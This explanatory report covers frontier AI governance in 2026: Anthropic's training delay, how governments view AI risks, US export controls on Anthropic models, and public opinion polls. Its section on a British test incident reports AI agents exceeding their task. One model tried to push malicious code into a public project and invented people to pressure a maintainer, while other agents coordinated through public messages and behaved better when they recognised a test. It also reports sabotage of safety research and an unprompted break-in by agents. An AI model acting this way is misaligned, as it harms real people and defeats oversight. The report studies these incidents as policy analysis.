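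Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company as wanting better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

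Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the same kind of filter that had made Fable's release possible in June. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no set end date. While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, the company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model, which it had hardly done with Mythos Preview.

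The third measure is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much time these steps would gain. The AI Futures Project, which models AI development, published its estimates the next day in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

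| Measure | What it would postpone | Median or modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
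| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's scientists can keep testing ideas while the large training run waits, then use what they learn when it starts. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even double that would be less than a week. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. That effect is also limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

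These estimates depend on a model of how AI would speed up its own development, which nobody has yet been able to check against events. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic continues the practice throughout that period, but so far it has promised only an experiment. All these estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting a date.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right even if the forecast is too, since Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while postponing the danger by only a few days. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which adds to what it gives up.

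Some critics think Anthropic's proposed slowdown is too small, whatever it costs the company. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

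A forecast of days gained also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it makes the weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and without being vetted. Amodei has said he may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

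## What do governments fear from frontier AI?

Government documents on frontier AI usually mix three fears: that criminals or hostile states will misuse a capability, that a rival state will have it first, and that nobody will be able to control it. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Claude Mythos, for example, the United States would lose part of its lead, and the thieves could use the model to attack power stations. If they ran it without monitoring, it might also do things they had not asked for.

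The fears call for different responses, which can conflict. A government that mainly fears misuse will want to restrict who can use the strongest models. One that fears a rival has a reason to build them faster, while fear of losing control of them is a reason to slow down.

In 2026, American documents have dealt mostly with attackers and China. Chinese documents discuss loss of control more openly, although Chinese officials also fear American models. The European Union lists both misuse and loss of control as risks. A British government institute has become more worried about control since it saw a model attack strangers.

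### The United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by crediting the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, then says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach and reported that Mythos had partly inspired an earlier version. The White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

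The order is meant to protect computer systems from "external threats" and American technology from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The only abilities it tells agencies to measure are "advanced cyber capabilities", and it doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. It also tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which assumes a human culprit. Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face without being told to.

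The Treasury has a leading part in the American response. The order told the Treasury Secretary to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also calls for better access to defensive tools for organisations such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. A small bank has few people to repair its software, so it would be an easy target for anyone with a model like Mythos.

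The worry about theft became much more specific on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. To distill a model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own weaker model to imitate the answers. This can cost far less than developing the same abilities independently.

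The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies called the campaigns "the core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

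The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also warned that distillation can remove guardrails, including those meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported.

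The September advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It is less clear how much the companies gained. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) cites one American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

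Fear of China also explains why Trump refused to slow down. In September, after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Amodei calling for a slowdown, he told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he is right, a slowdown could be dangerous even if it made American models safer. TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier* also quotes him as blaming "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

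### China

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control over AI almost two years before this summer's incidents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea from a regulator's framework to a speech by President Xi Jinping.

| Date | Official text | What it says about control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI safety framework, released under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
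| September 2025 | Expanded framework | AI could make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it seeks power |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |

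According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a newer framework includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. This is close to the main fear of the American lab staff who signed the July statement.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans don't expect, and might even threaten human survival.

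*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Still, the Party's own journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership objected.

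The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also worries about faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons whose mistakes could quickly escalate a conflict, and poorer countries being left with no say over the technology. According to World Bank figures cited in the essay, a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

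Two weeks earlier, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had set out more practical concerns. In *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, a report on the agency's press conference, Zhou Yifei (2026) describes plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang Ruomeng, an agency official, said the agency would push companies to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents and software flaws.

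Wang also talked about job losses, deepfakes, invasions of privacy and people becoming emotionally dependent on AI. The planning agency promised to monitor job losses more closely and to make the social safety net better suited to new kinds of work. It therefore officially recognises job losses as a danger, which the American companies' safety frameworks leave out.

At the same event, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world this year and that a Chinese model had helped in the response to one of them, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). He was probably referring to an AI's break-in at Hugging Face. The company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after more restricted American models proved less useful, apparently because their safeguards against misuse hindered the investigation.

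Chinese officials also fear what American models could do to China. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical information systems. The Straits Times also points to a risk from China's own models, citing Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got past the limits of a British test environment in August.

Despite all these warnings, Beijing dismissed September's American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had also written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, which gave Chinese officials some reason to see his proposal as a plan to keep China behind.

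In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) had urged the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently and fit their models with guardrails, so the idea that developers should be careful was not itself the problem. Zhong compared OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers, and blamed the break-in on how little attention America gives to safety.

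Qing Yuan similarly criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls, forming exclusive clubs and defining national security too broadly. Beijing seems to object mainly to rules that would preserve an American lead, and much less to the claim that AI could escape control.

Chinese companies are not slowing down either. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If it succeeds, it will have automated much of the work that the July signers feared would be automated. Despite its alarm, the *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for a slowdown.

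### The European Union

The EU's clearest list of fears is in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure
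- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control

The first three are mainly about misuse, though a model acting on its own could also manipulate people or attack a network. The code also asks developers to look for other risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights.

None of the four is about a rival state getting ahead. This may be because the code is a guide to product safety, so a developer's nationality matters less. Europe also has few frontier developers, so it has little lead to protect.

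The EU's list is much broader than the American order's, and it affects American companies that sell in Europe. European law is partly why OpenAI's policies cover manipulation again.

### The British incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both what people could do with a model and how the model behaves when nobody tells it to do harm. In one set of tests, AISI checked whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started sabotage on its own, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised the test.

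The July 2026 incident, after which the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, began when staff tested the hacking ability of seven models with a challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer noticed the code and rejected it. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

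The institute found no resulting real-world harm. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. The institute admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

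In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the scenario to examine whether Mythos 5 simply thought that the people were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

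These results make an honest misunderstanding less plausible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were in a test. Their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

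The institute now gives more weight to loss of control. In its report on the incident, it says that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their instructions inside a research organisation, as well as from people who misuse public models. It draws only limited conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions, and says it doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### The talks and declarations of November

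The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. When Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

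Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in Shanghai.

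Military AI is a natural place for the American and Chinese governments to start cooperating. If either country's system misidentified an exercise as an attack and fired without human approval, both countries could end up in a war that neither wanted. Both can therefore benefit from keeping people in charge of weapons, even while they compete to build the better model.

Trump also seems to have become more cautious about the most advanced systems. By November he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super", a remark that jacquesthibs used as a headline. This contrasts sharply with "whoever wins AI, wins", but one remark is weak evidence of a change in policy.

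On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In July, according to Zhong Yan, Guterres had endorsed Xi's proposals and their emphasis on making AI safe and widely available. Beijing and the UN leadership therefore both worry about unequal access, a concern that hardly appears in the American documents.

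The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published on 9 November, deals mainly with accidents and poorly tested models. Its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Had a laboratory received an alert this summer about agents attacking strangers, it could have checked its own tests for the same behaviour. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

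Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A missing signature is poor evidence that a company is unafraid. Google, for example, signed the EU's more detailed code of practice in 2025, though Meta also refused to sign that.

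## How have governments limited who may use frontier models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing. The department lifted its controls after 18 days, but critics on the left and the right say the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. In August the European Union gained a legal power to restrict models. China has reviewed chatbots before launch since 2023, mainly to control their content.

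### The voluntary review

Under the White House order of 2 June, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, since the model goes to those partners first.

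An earlier draft, which Axios described in May, included a request for at least 90 days before public release. The final order includes a request for a shorter period, and a provision that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not prevent officials from using other laws to stop a release.

### The letter of 12 June

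Three days after Anthropic released the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a familiar tool of export law that his department had never used so broadly.

American exporters normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence to send a product to a given destination. The Commerce Department can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. A chipmaker might, for example, need a licence to supply one Chinese customer while its other sales continue as before.

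Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. It applied to people already in the country through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law can treat this as sending it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this rule. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut out Americans too.

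Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers of a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking.

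Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled a model over every narrow bypass, no frontier company could release anything. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

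More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

Officials described the problem as far more serious, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Amazon and five other companies had gained access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it used for comparison, so others can check its claim. The government has not published its evidence.

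The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and of failing to take seriously a request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described this release to Anthropic as the first test case for the new order. A person close to the company told Reuters, whose report Dawn carried, that officials had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. If so, Anthropic cooperated much as the order described but still had to withdraw the model three days after launch.

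Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

The department's legal case had a basic weakness, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has exported a model when only the model's answers leave the company. Fable's customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

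In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

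The best argument for the department is that a foreign company with access to a model's answers may eventually use distillation to get much of what the weights contain. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The department would have to explain why laborious copying matters for AI models but not for ordinary software.

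Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. That fits a fear of China and Russia, but it is a strange basis for excluding Canadians. The second, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn cites an expert who says the department had never used this power before.

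On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the department to ask whether it had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 law. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were legal. Without a ruling, another company that received the same kind of letter would be as unsure as Anthropic was about whether it would win a challenge.

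### The first users allowed back

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic.

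Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards was restored first. This makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who had access, since a list of approved institutions excludes most attackers and a filter might not. According to Semafor, officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

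Foreign partners had to wait even if nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. European officials and other American allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. For instance, a power company in an allied country could have been using Mythos to search its own systems for flaws on 11 June and lost access the next day, while its attackers would still have had their own tools.

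The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in routine coding. It adds that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the bypass was probably less alarming than officials had first feared.

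Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

### GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but officials asked for a limited preview. OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

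Accounts differ on who chose the 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each participant and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI, however, wrote that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. Approving each company would give the government much more power than receiving a list of them.

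OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it shouldn't become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. On 8 July, after the restriction had lasted about 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The episode weakens the theory that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, because OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, also had to hold back its model. But OpenAI received a request before it launched its model, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after it had already launched.

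### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August, as the June order required, and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details.

People who attended the briefings have described some of the contents. Axios learned that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. One source said the government was, in effect, telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also want to see models as close to launch as possible. The review may therefore miss dangers that arise while a company is still training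 a model or using it internally.

The framework exempts open-weight models, although the Daily Signal reported that officials might add them later. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, which is a practical reason for the exemption but also a reason to examine the model before release. Under the present rules, a company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

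One worry about the secrecy is that companies that know the rules can prepare for them, while a start-up has to guess whether its next model will be covered. Smaller developers also told Fortune that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

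The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no independent expert would catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem compatible with keeping the test secret. For example, a hospital could learn how to qualify for early access without learning how the NSA measures hacking skill.

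### Voluntary, or a licence by another name?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and penalizes those that act without it. As far as outsiders know, the August framework includes no such requirement or penalty. The June letter imposed both, but under export law and for models already in use.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, while acknowledging that no single step created one. It considers the Anthropic order an implicit threat that makes every later request hard to refuse. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), as did the journalist Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

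The Center also calls the letter a stark contradiction of the executive order. That overstates the legal conflict, because the order provides only that its own section creates no licensing power. But a company deciding whether to cooperate will care more about what happened to Anthropic than about which law the department used.

Some evidence also supports the official position. OpenAI describes its delay as voluntary, both restrictions ended within three weeks, and a company can still avoid review by releasing an open model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets the order as a rejection of licensing, but notes that the order creates a government test that can identify when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

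The Anthropic case comes closest to showing what happens when a company refuses a government request. Both sides say that officials first made an informal request and that a binding order followed the same day. Anthropic denies that it refused, but officials found its response inadequate, which was enough to prompt the order. After this, no developer could safely assume that a request from Washington was optional.

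"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June. It is less certain that the term fits the months since, because the rules are secret and outsiders can't tell how often officials have asked a company to hold a model back. Courts also have little to review when a company agrees to a request. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit scheme without a statutory basis would quickly fail in court, which gives the administration a good reason to keep the arrangement informal.

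As of December 2026, the controls on Fable and Mythos are gone and the scheme is still officially voluntary. The framework was unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic's complaint in June was similar. The company accepted that the government should have such a power but wanted a law to define it.

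### Powers in Europe and China

The EU already has a law on AI, the AI Act, and China has rules on generative AI. Both are public, but they deal with different dangers.

| Measure | What officials can do | When they can do it | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Require a licence for foreign access | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; emerging technology essential to national security | June 2026, for AI models |
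| US voluntary framework | Examine a model for up to 30 days and help choose its first users | The developer agrees and the model passes a classified threshold | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | "Where necessary and appropriate" | 2 August 2026 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Require a security assessment; order a company to suspend a service | The service could shape public opinion or mobilise people; suspension follows serious or uncorrected violations | 15 August 2023 |

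Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to take these steps. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask for safety measures if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. The article doesn't apply this stricter test to withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher step. The Commission would probably still need strong evidence to request a withdrawal, because EU law requires its actions to be proportionate and a company could challenge them in court.

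Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers adequate safety commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Lutnick and Anthropic reached a similar settlement, but they had no published procedure to follow.

Neither European companies nor American ones selling in Europe need the Commission's approval before they launch a model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risks themselves and report serious incidents to regulators. According to Axios, the US framework had no public equivalent of this duty in September. The Commission's power is limited to the EU market, so a European withdrawal of Fable would leave it available to Americans, whereas Washington's letter took it away from Europeans.

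China comes closer to requiring permission in advance. Under its 2023 measures, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and have foreign services blocked. But the measures deal largely with content, such as material that could undermine the state, along with privacy and discrimination. A model's ability to hack does not by itself trigger the assessment.

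The measures also exempt models that a company develops and uses but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore automate its own research with a model that has not gone through this review, even though Chinese officials have warned about AI that accelerates its own progress.

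## What does the public fear?

Given a list of possible harms from AI, Americans most often worry about lost jobs, people becoming unable to think for themselves, and false information. When asked directly whether AI could threaten human survival, nearly three in four say this also concerns them. Most of the detailed polls from 2026 are American, but two international surveys show how much opinion differs elsewhere.

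### Jobs come first

Anthropic (2026), a company that sells AI, commissioned the largest survey. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally, and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Of the respondents, 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that people can't think for themselves), and 52% about misinformation. At least a quarter but fewer than half were worried about each of the other 17 harms.

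In a survey published by Anthropic, job loss was the most common fear in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Anthropic has an interest in what the public thinks of AI, but it also published unflattering results, including that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

The sample is a bigger problem than the sponsor. YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out all polls of this kind because they can be badly biased. It cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a randomly recruited panel. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points accounts for chance but not for this kind of bias.

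Polls with random samples also find widespread pessimism about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 adults on whether AI would lead to more American jobs, fewer, or make little difference over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer was 71%, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a May survey of 3,270 adults conducted with Bentley University, found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Neither question compared job loss with other dangers, so the results show how many people expect it, but not whether it is their greatest fear.

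People are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 70% of 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone thought AI would reduce job opportunities. Only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked workers at about the same time about losing a job or having their hours cut, 41% were worried. The figure may be higher partly because shorter hours are easier to imagine than an obsolete profession.

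The same gap appears when the question isn't about work. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it would be for them personally.

### Concern about human survival

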